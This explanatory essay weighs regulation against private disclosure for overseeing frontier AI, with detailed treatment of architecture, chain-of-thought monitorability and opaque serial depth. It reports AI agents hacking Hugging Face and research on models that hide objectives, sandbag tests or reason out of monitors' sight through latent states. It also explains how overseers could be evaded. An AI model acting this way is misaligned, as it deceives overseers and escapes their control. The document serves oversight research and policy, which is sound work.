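# Regulation or private disclosure of model architecture as the main route to oversight of frontier AI

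## The two routes and the terms of the question

Oversight of frontier AI means that people outside an AI company can find out whether its most capable systems are safe enough, and can act when they are not. There are two main routes to it. Under formal regulation, a state makes binding rules, gives a public body the power to demand information, and punishes companies that break the rules. Under private disclosure, a company shows confidential information to outsiders it chooses, who sign a contract not to pass it on. Much of the argument over which route should take priority concerns a model's architecture, the design of the computation it performs.

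Outside evaluators with broad access to an AI company can still be denied access to its model architecture, as an arrangement from October 2026 shows. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

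Most companies would keep customer records and legal advice from a visitor, and a safety reviewer can usually manage without them. Architecture is harder to leave out. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it still generally tries to share architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, but Anthropic decides when they do.

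### The events of 2026

The METR arrangement came during a busy few months. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* covers much of what happened.

- July: hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents work together to hack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.
- 26 August: METR publishes a brief inquiry into the incident, which METR's *Featured Research* lists under that date.
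- 1 September: the news site The Information reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that makes it more powerful but reveals less of its thinking.
- 12 September: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promises embedded review, in which outsiders work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promises the same.
- 29 September: six technology companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety pledges.
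- 15 October: Anthropic announces METR's access.
- October: the Journal reports that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers, about a week after security staff first questioned them in September. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, and they dispute this.
- 16 November: OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors, whom OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

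### What a model consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term includes models that a company uses only internally, which can pose risks before any customer uses them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

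Most language models work in roughly the same way. Software cuts the input text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that multiply and add them in a prescribed pattern. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

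The weights are the numbers that the layers use in those multiplications. They start out more or less random. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous number of examples and tasks, measures how far each result falls short, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. Engineers design the architecture before training, specifying how many layers there are, how they connect, and what passes from one step of the calculation to the next. Running the model requires both the weights and the architecture, but someone with only the architecture can train a rival on the same design if they have enough data and chips.

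Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought, messages and actions. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a single pass through a model can carry a line of thought only so far, a limit that researchers call the model's depth. To solve a hard problem, the model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back as input, and continues from there. These notes, called its chain of thought, are an incomplete record of what happens inside the model, but people can read them, and developers have caught misbehaviour by doing so.

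Architecture affects monitorability because it determines how much work a model can do between written notes. If a design lets a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers rather than text, a process researchers call latent reasoning or "neuralese", an overseer may have less to read. The September report on Astra caused such alarm because of this possibility.

### Why companies keep architecture secret

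The most obvious reason for companies to keep model architecture secret is commercial. The Wall Street Journal describes the internal designs of OpenAI's models as among the company's most closely guarded secrets, and says they could decide who wins the commercial race. According to Hashim, the technique reported for Astra would get more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model. A competitor who learned of it could try it in their next training run.

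Designs are also unusually easy to leak. To steal a model's weights, a thief has to copy a very large file out of a guarded system, but the central idea of an architecture may be short enough to explain in a conversation. A contract can forbid reviewers to repeat that idea, but they will still know it when they start their next job. Attackers also target reviewers, and every organisation that holds a secret gives them another place to steal it from. METR's *Updates* include a notice from August 2026 about two security incidents, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed METR's publicly reachable systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

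There is also a safety argument for secrecy, which deserves consideration even though it suits the companies. When METR published a study in November of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed much of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the explanation given by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. He was talking about what speeds up research, which may or may not include architecture, but the same reasoning applies to a design that makes models stronger and harder to monitor, because it is worse for five companies to have it than for one. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, raised a similar fear in September about starting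 an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor.

This is a good argument against publishing an architecture, but a much weaker one against showing it to six people in a locked room or to a government inspector bound by confidentiality. How much weaker depends on how well those people keep secrets.

### Three audiences

People use "transparency" to mean disclosure to the public, to a government or to a chosen outside reviewer. The debate gets muddled when people use an objection to one kind of disclosure against another. For instance, trade secrecy is often a sound reason not to publish a design, but it is not by itself an argument against regulation, because a company can give a regulator a document that the public never sees.

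When only a reviewer sees the evidence, the public loses much more in some cases than in others. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work, and commented on five passages that Anthropic had redacted before publication. Anthropic justified four of the redactions as "intellectual property protection", though METR noted that one of those four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. The private route worked about as its supporters would hope in this case, since METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk.

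However, METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check.

Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had objected to this kind of arrangement in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that an auditor needs something settled to audit against. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. A reviewer's verdict is therefore a judgment call, and a field cannot develop safety standards from judgments if it never sees the reasons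 for them. The November study partly supports her argument. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. A third group of scientists might have helped interpret the evidence, but could not because it was redacted.

Her argument has less force for some questions about architecture. Whether a model passes numerical states from one step to the next, or only text, is a matter of fact, and one competent person with access to the code could probably settle it. What that fact implies for safety is a different matter, and there she seems to me—

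on the evidence of the November study—to be right.

The 2026 agreements mostly leave out governments as an audience. Government officials can receive a secret and keep it, as a reviewer does, but they may also have legal powers to use it. They may or may not have the expertise to understand it.

### Four questions that separate the routes

The two routes differ in who can demand information, who sees it, who may publish it and who can act on it.

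| | Formal regulation | Private disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand it? | A public body, with penalties for refusal | Nobody, until the company signs a contract |
| Who sees it? | Officials, and anyone the law lets them consult | The people the company agrees to admit |
| Who may publish it? | The public body, within legal limits | The reviewer, within the contract's limits |
| Who can act on it? | Regulators and courts | The company, and others only through pressure |

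Private reviewers are weakest on the right to demand. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported at the time of the Accord that no law required third-party evaluation, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Even agreed terms are not always met. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had an agreement for five business days of access to Astra before its release but got four. It disclosed the shortfall but could do little else.

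The company also has considerable control over what reviewers see. Under the November agreements, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A regulator with inspection powers could choose which employees to interview, if the statute allowed it.

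Publication and action are more closely connected than the table suggests. A regulator can act on evidence it never publishes, but a private reviewer cannot fine a company or halt a training run, so it has influence mainly by telling people what it found. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident had a large effect this way, and The Wall Street Journal credits it with laying the groundwork for a national panic over AI safety. A redaction therefore does more harm under private disclosure than under regulation, because it weakens the reviewer's main means of influence.

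States can act without waiting for a reviewer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit like this follows an incident, whereas private reviewers can inspect a model while it is still in training, and the company can fix a fault the same week without going to court.

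Anthropic likens its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison is accurate about what the examiners can see, but not about their power to make demands or to act, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can compel the bank and METR does not. Clubic notes that Anthropic concedes the parallel is imperfect.

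### What "main route" means

The main route is the one that should provide oversight if the other fails. If regulation is the main route, a company that cancels its contract with a private reviewer, or narrows it until the reviewer sees nothing important, still owes information to a regulator. If private disclosure is the main route, a competent reviewer is still examining the model's design even when legislators pass nothing workable or the agency can't hire anyone who understands it.

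Few participants want only one route. Kokotajlo wants the law to require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Fathom, a non-profit, has pushed legislation for "independent verification organizations" to check the companies' work, NPR reports. Under both proposals, people outside government would do the inspecting, and the law would give them access. Among those who welcome voluntary agreements, the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI for admitting good assessors when nobody forced it to, but says the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

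For now, oversight in the United States relies mostly on private disclosure, as the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Private disclosure covers architecture least well. Anthropic withholds designs by default. OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive includes source code and technical documentation, which might or might not reveal a design, depending on the files. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

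## Why a model's architecture matters for oversight

An overseer who knows a model's architecture can calculate how much reasoning the model can do before it has to write anything down. This is the most useful safety information in a design. Reading the model's output is a poor substitute, because some designs write ordinary English notes while also passing internal numbers through a second channel that nobody can read.

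### Why a standard transformer has to write things down

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a design from 2017. Suppose someone asks one to apply a complicated rule to a number, apply it again to the result, and continue for a thousand rounds. Unless the rule has a shortcut, each round must wait for the previous one to finish, so the transformer's ability to do a huge amount of arithmetic in parallel doesn't help. How much arithmetic it can do in sequence during one pass depends mainly on how many layers it has.

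Numbers enter at the bottom layer and move up. Each layer also has an attention mechanism, which draws on what the model computed for earlier tokens, but attention in layer 40 can use only what the model had computed for them by the end of layer 39. Each result that builds on an earlier one must therefore come from a higher layer, so the number of layers limits how many such steps the model can take in a row. If a 100-layer model works out something useful at layer 90, only the last ten layers can use it.

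*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a standard transformer can pass information from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text it writes, which it reads again from the bottom layer on its next pass. A 100-layer model facing a problem that needs 1,000 layers of consecutive work must therefore write intermediate results into its chain of thought, probably many times.

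Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, gives this argument some formal backing. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites a classic result about planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow computation can solve that problem in general, however much of it runs in parallel. Planning is what an overseer would most like to see. But results of this kind describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so they don't prove that a particular model with 100 layers is unable to plan a particular theft without writing out its reasoning.

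### Designs that remove the need for text

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, runs some of its layers more than once before it picks a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs layers 2 and 3 three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The model therefore does eight layers of consecutive work with four layers' worth of weights.

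For an overseer, a looped model with an effective depth of eight layers is no worse than an ordinary eight-layer model, which any company could have built without objection. But the looped model's depth can be easier to increase. To double an ordinary model's depth, a developer has to build and train twice as many layers, while some looped designs let the number of loops vary from one pass to the next.

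Companies have reasons to limit the number of loops. Each loop uses computing power, so on a fixed budget a model that loops more can write fewer tokens. Repeating a layer also reapplies the same knowledge, while adding a new layer makes room for more. Astral Codex Ten infers that OpenAI found the best balance at a handful of loops. That balance could change as costs and training methods do.

COCONUT, a method from researchers at Meta, feeds the output of the model's last layer directly back into the first layer as the next input, without converting it to a token. This output is a list of thousands of numbers. The model can repeat this for as many steps as its developer allows, and each step adds another pass through all the layers.

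A model's internal state can carry far more information than the token it outputs. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. The model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so each choice conveys at most 18 bits of information. The internal state behind that choice consists of 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits, which is 1,024 times as much.

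COCONUT also changes how training affects the intermediate steps. An ordinary model makes a discrete choice when it picks a token, and the usual method of adjusting weights can't pass backwards through that choice. COCONUT makes no such choice between its intermediate steps, so training can shape each internal state purely by how useful it is to the next step, with no human examples to pull it towards anything a person would recognise. The lack of examples also makes these models hard to train, as Astral Codex Ten explains, because the internet has plenty of text in which people work through problems in words but none in which they do so in lists of 1,152 numbers.

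A model can also produce text and hidden reasoning at the same time. In the full-bandwidth transformer, a 2026 design, the model writes tokens in the normal way but also carries an internal state into its next pass. A reviewer who reads only the transcript might notice nothing unusual.

Several agents can exchange internal states instead of messages, or one agent can store such states in a memory and load them later. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that such a memory removes any limit on unreadable reasoning that an overseer could calculate from the number of layers, the width of the model and the number of tokens. The model can load an unreadable state, build on it and store the result, and it can repeat this indefinitely.

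### The case for protecting readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues warned about new architectures more than a year before the Astra reports. Their paper had about 40 authors, including staff of OpenAI (among them Jakub Pachocki), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute.

They give two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal misbehaviour. On hard enough tasks, the model needs to write its reasoning down, for the reasons above. On easier tasks, it may still do so out of habit. The first reason is a much stronger safeguard, because training can change a habit. If a model could do a whole task without writing its reasoning down, an overseer can learn very little from a chain of thought that looks harmless.

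When a model has to reason in text, only some of its reasoning must appear there, and the model could in principle use English words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly don't, because they learned what words mean by predicting human writing and tend to keep using them that way. Models caught cheating on a test or following a malicious instruction have often written that they were doing so, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". Reading this text has also helped researchers notice when a model had detected that it was being tested and when a test was flawed.

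"Chain of Thought Monitorability" calls this opportunity fragile, and new architectures are only one of the threats it describes. Enough reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers, can make the model's notes drift away from legible English. Rewarding notes that look good can make them a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. Even rewarding only the final answer for looking good can affect the notes, since the same weights produce both. An overseer who has confirmed that a model is an ordinary transformer has ruled out one of these problems and still has to ask about the rest.

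They also acknowledge that some limits would remain with any architecture. Some harmful acts need little reasoning, and there will be more of them as companies trust AI with more tasks. A sufficiently capable model may also learn to hide its reasoning. They add that a rigid commitment to preserving today's chain of thought could get in the way of better safety methods, such as training a model to reason in safer ways. They therefore recommend only that developers measure monitorability, weigh it when deciding what to train and release, and, if they choose an architecture that reduces it, explain why in their published safety documentation.

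Overseers could instead read the internal numbers directly. Researchers have made progress on this, and some at Google DeepMind argue that they can often tell what the internal states of one experimental model, DiffusionGemma, encode. Redwood Research, the AI safety group where Sheffield and colleagues did their work, doubts that such methods can replace readable text soon, and expects them to become less effective as models grow. Its researchers also expect a model that reasons internally to think in less human ways, such as following several lines of reasoning at once. If they are right, these methods would be least effective on large models that reason internally, where overseers would need them most.

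### Measuring hidden reasoning from a design

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind quantified the argument about layers. They treat the model's whole computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations that each take one or two inputs, and measure its depth, which is the number of operations on the longest path. They use this measure rather than a count of layers because engineers disagree about what a layer is and some layers do more than others.

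Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size:

depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The size limit matters because an astronomically large lookup table could otherwise replace any computation with a very shallow one. In their version, the circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of the model's weights.

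Next, someone marks the points in the computation that people can read, such as the tokens. Each marked point is a function of earlier marked points, and that function has a depth. The system's opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths, or the longest run of consecutive work the model can do between one readable point and the next.

Most of the depth in a transformer comes from long sums. To add eight numbers two at a time, a circuit first adds four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the last pair, so it needs three rounds. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. A sum over 16,000 numbers needs only 14 rounds, so making a model wider adds little depth.

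Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated limits by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. A calculation like this can take several hours. They also released a program that takes seconds but gives answers about 28% too high. The program needs only the architecture, so a company could run it before training a model.

Their definition doesn't specify which points count as readable. Redwood's version, which its researchers call NLS depth, mainly tries to specify this. A point counts as readable if the model learned from human material to produce text there, or something else people understand, such as code. The developer must also not have added new symbols with no human meaning, or retrained the model to encode another kind of data in the text.

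The last condition closes a loophole. A company could add two components to a COCONUT-style model, one that translates each internal state into a few paragraphs of English and another that translates the paragraphs back. Redwood still counts this design as deep because, although everything passes through text, the text could be meaningless to a human reader.

Redwood also allows each operation in the circuit to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, which lets one operation do more. As a result, Sheffield and colleagues get a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of Google DeepMind's figure for the same model. A depth therefore means little on its own, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend giving a secret architecture's depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated the same way.

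For a standard transformer, they give this approximation:

opaque serial depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (how many numbers the model carries for each token), and S is the context length (how many tokens it can take into account). The half-brackets mean "round up".

The formula comes from six sums that each layer performs one after another. Three run over the hidden size, and a fourth runs over the feed-forward block, which is usually four times as wide and so takes two extra rounds. Another runs over an attention head of about 128 numbers, which takes seven rounds, and the last runs over the context. Everything else in the layer adds about eight rounds, so the formula's constant is 8 + 7 + 2 = 17. For Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers, a hidden size of 1,152 and a context of 32,768, the formula gives 26 × 76 = 1,976, close to the detailed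 count of 1,954.

### A worked example

A larger model might have 100 layers, a hidden size of 16,384 (2¹⁴) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷). Each layer would then contribute (4 × 14) + 17 + 17 = 90, for a total depth of 9,000.

| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no chain of thought | 100 × 90 | 9,000 |
| Standard model, 1,000 tokens of chain of thought | 100 × 90, since each token is readable | 9,000 |
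| Whole stack looped twice | 2 × 9,000 | 18,000 |
| Whole stack looped ten times | 10 × 9,000 | 90,000 |
| 1,000 latent steps, as in COCONUT | 1,000 × 9,000 | 9,000,000 |

Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The model that loops twice has a depth just over 17,000, and the latent reasoner has more than 500 times that depth.

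Ordinary growth would take a very long time to produce a gap like that. Doubling the context of the example model adds 100 to its depth, and doubling the hidden size adds 400. Among open models, depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights active at once. Sheffield and colleagues combine this with a fivefold yearly increase in training computation and estimate that depth grows about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. At that rate, looping the stack twice increases depth as much as about three and a half years of growth, and a thousand latent steps increase it as much as more than thirty years.

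The example also shows that an overseer learns very little from being told only that a model is "looped". A 50-layer model that loops twice has the same depth of 9,000 as the ordinary model in the first row. An overseer needs to know the number of layers and loops, including the largest number of loops the company actually uses, because the same weights may run at different depths in different products.

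### Where the measure goes wrong

A low NLS depth doesn't mean that a model's chain of thought is honest or even legible. The depth stays the same if training turns the chain of thought into gibberish, or if the developer rewards the model for keeping it tidy or trains the model to compress several steps of written reasoning into a single pass. Redwood chose this deliberately because it wanted a number that a company could know before training, when nobody can predict how readable the chain of thought will be.

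Overseers have to fill the gap by testing the text directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes having one AI model score another's chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed for the answer). Such tests measure something closer to what an overseer cares about, but they work only on a finished model and cover only the tasks someone thought to include.

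The measured depth is sometimes too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from China, stands out on Redwood's chart because each of its 61 layers runs two long but trivial balancing routines. Each routine adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. But each handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so a plan could not be hidden there. Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition. Without the routines, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter.

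Kimi-K3, another open model, is harder to assess. It carries information from token to token through a running internal state, which gives it more depth than a plain transformer of its size. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers. A company's engineers and an outside reviewer may disagree about how concerning it is.

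Exchanges between agents cause a different problem. If agents pass internal states in a chain, the chain adds to the depth, as it should. But suppose a company's agents already use very deep latent reasoning, and the company switches them from sending each other English messages to sending internal states. Thousands of agents working at the same time can now share reasoning that people can't read, yet the longest path may barely change. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation that takes place without passing through readable text, which would rise sharply in this case.

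A shallow model can also learn from a deep one. Redwood warns that a model trained to imitate a latent reasoner might pick up skills it couldn't have developed alone, such as hiding messages in innocent-looking text. A reviewer couldn't detect this from the shallow model's architecture, and would have to ask which other models the company used in training.

None of these errors is large enough to hide a switch to full latent reasoning. The measure is good at detecting a thousandfold change but unreliable for a change of 25%. Unfortunately, the only real dispute so far is about a change of perhaps twofold or threefold.

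### What is known about Astra

The Information's September report, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, caused the alarm. According to Hashim, it cited an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". The source identified Astra's technique as recurrent depth. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the technique as covering only part of the architecture.

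Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's model from 2023. He and several colleagues said The Information had caused undue alarm, and that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. He expected chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and promised more details later. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence.

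If his figure is right, Astra is far from a COCONUT-style latent reasoner. It would still have to write down much of its work on long problems, and the fear that OpenAI had already abandoned readable reasoning would be wrong. Astral Codex Ten adds that another company could have reached the same depth by adding layers, and nobody outside the company would have heard about it.

The figure constrains Astra's depth less than it seems to, however. OpenAI never disclosed how many layers GPT-4 has, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a depth. GPT-4 may also be the wrong comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor without contradicting Pachocki's statement. At the rate open models' depth has grown, an increase that large would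 take between three and six years.

The best evidence of a change comes from OpenAI's own system card for Astra, published on 3 September, which describes the model's tests and risks. According to Sheffield and colleagues, it shows that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of OpenAI's earlier models. They call the cause "unclear" but consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

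Other causes are possible. Astra may have gone through more reinforcement learning, or through training that put more pressure on its notes. Korbak and colleagues had predicted that either could reduce monitorability without a change in architecture. Pachocki's remark about reasons unrelated to architecture also suggests other causes.

A reviewer who could see the architectures of Astra and its predecessor could quickly calculate both depths. If they were nearly equal, looping would be an unlikely cause, and the reviewer could look at training instead. A threefold increase would make looping a much more likely cause, but proving it would take an experiment, such as testing the monitorability of otherwise similar models with different numbers of loops. The public has only the result of OpenAI's tests and one ratio, which aren't enough to narrow down the cause any further.

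Many critics worried less about Astra than about what might follow. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, wrote that he didn't know whether Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report. He feared that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence. Several experts told Kahn that the move would normalize the technique and lead other companies to extend it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry".

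Pachocki answered a question about how deep Astra is, but his critics were mostly asking how deep the next model will be. Disclosing Astra's present design would not settle that question. A reviewer who saw each new model's architecture before training could at least notice any increase in depth.

### What an architecture cannot show

A model's goals come from its training, not its architecture. A developer could train two models with the same architecture and get one that reports its mistakes and another that conceals them. A reviewer who knew only the architecture couldn't tell which was which, and would have to test the models, study their weights or look at how the company trained them.

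Depth limits how much reasoning a model could do without writing it out, but the model may do far less than that limit allows. Low depth supports the fairly strong claim that long and difficult plans have to pass through text at some point. High depth removes that reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that any hidden scheming takes place. A deep model may still write out most of its reasoning because it learned to.

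A model's architecture also does not reveal how the company behaves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together the attack on Hugging Face. The models' design had left readable evidence, as it should. Hashim reports that many believe OpenAI could have stopped the attack much sooner if it had monitored that text better.

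## How much access outside reviewers need

The access a reviewer needs depends on the claim under review. A reviewer can find out whether a model can write a computer virus by asking it to write one. To check whether the company followed its own release procedure, the reviewer needs meeting minutes, emails and people to interview, and the model itself is almost no help. Knowing the model's architecture is essential for testing one important kind of claim but makes little difference to several others.

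### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access to an AI model, using terms mostly adapted from software testing. Black-box access lets a reviewer send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next token, or some of its activations, which are the numbers its layers produce as it processes an input. White-box access lets the reviewer see all the weights and activations and fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Outside-the-box access covers the company's information about the model, including training data, source code, internal documents and test results.

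Researchers disagree about where architecture belongs in this scheme. Casper and colleagues classify source code and documentation as outside-the-box access, so a design document would fall there too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists architecture with weights and activations as part of white-box access. The disagreement matters because a company can disclose the architecture without giving access to weights and activations, or the reverse. It can describe how the layers connect in a short document and withhold the weights, or it can let a reviewer read activations through an interface that hides those connections.

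### What a model can do

Black-box access is often enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability. If the model writes working attack code for a reviewer, it has that ability regardless of its design.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argue that every audit should have at least this much access. It gives the auditor concrete evidence about the actual system, works regardless of the system's internal design, and lets the auditor repeat a query as often as necessary. They add that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That holds only if the reviewer and the public are using the same system, which is sometimes not the case. According to Brundage and colleagues, providers have swapped in compressed or weaker models when their servers were overloaded, without telling evaluators, and have updated models during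 a test.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why it is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so reviewers have to guess which ones matter and are likely to miss a failure that only an odd input would trigger. Reviewers also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so they may not know whether the model was unable to answer or a filter blocked the answer. A developer that knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

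Some of these problems are easy to solve. The company can give reviewers a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, so that filters don't affect the results. It can also let them fine-tune the model, since a little extra training may reveal an ability that ordinary questions did not. Even so, the model may be capable of worse behaviour than reviewers find.

Casper and colleagues wrote partly in response to industry lobbying for narrow access. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs against outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google had a reasonable point about performance, because the code that trains a model reveals little about what the model learned. But reviewers may also need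 to verify other things, and source code is much more useful for some of them.

Architecture is mostly irrelevant to what a model can do. The exception is a looped model, which reviewers should test at the highest number of loops in use, because testing with fewer loops could underestimate what the model can do.

### Whether a model hides something

A model might pursue a goal its developers did not intend while behaving well whenever someone asks about it. Samuel Marks and colleagues built such a model in 2025 and asked teams of researchers to work out what was wrong with it.

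Researchers trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to identify this objective without being told what it was. According to *AuditBench* (2026), three of them found it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) contrast a team that succeeded with access to the weights and training data with the team that failed when it could only query the model through an API.

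This auditing game is good evidence that black-box access can be too little, but we can't tell from it how much the weights contributed, because the losing team had neither the weights nor the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes much of the success to samples of the training data. If that is right, a company that gave reviewers every activation but no training data would be withholding what they need more.

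It was also a single game with four teams, and researchers can't rerun it with the same people, who now know the answer. *AuditBench* avoids this problem by having an AI agent audit 56 models with hidden behaviours. The agent did best with black-box tools. That may be partly because it lacked skill with the other tools, but the result is still a reason not to assume that more access always produces a better audit.

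Models may also hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that auditors who could examine models' internals still misjudged most of the models, and that being allowed to train the models helped the auditors most.

A reviewer looking for a hidden objective should therefore ask for training data, permission to fine-tune, and access to internals, probably in that order. Knowing the architecture would help in planning the work, because an engineer reading a model's activations needs to know which ones carry information forward, and might overlook a channel the company never mentioned.

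### Trading access for data and computing power

Companies resist deep access because it exposes trade secrets. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues simulated three audits to investigate when something else could substitute for it. In each, they varied the auditor's access to the model's internals, the number of queries it could make, and its computing power.

The auditor in these simulations is a probe, a small neural network that learns from labelled examples. It receives whatever the access level allows and produces an estimate or a verdict. Goyal and colleagues measured computing power by the number of parameters, or weights, in the probe. They ran each combination of resources 64 times and compared the scores. Where two combinations score equally well, an auditor could in principle trade some of one resource for more of another.

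The fairness audit used 1,650 small classifiers, models that make a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers. One of those numbers marks which of two groups a case belongs to. The auditor had to estimate the fairness gap:

fairness gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

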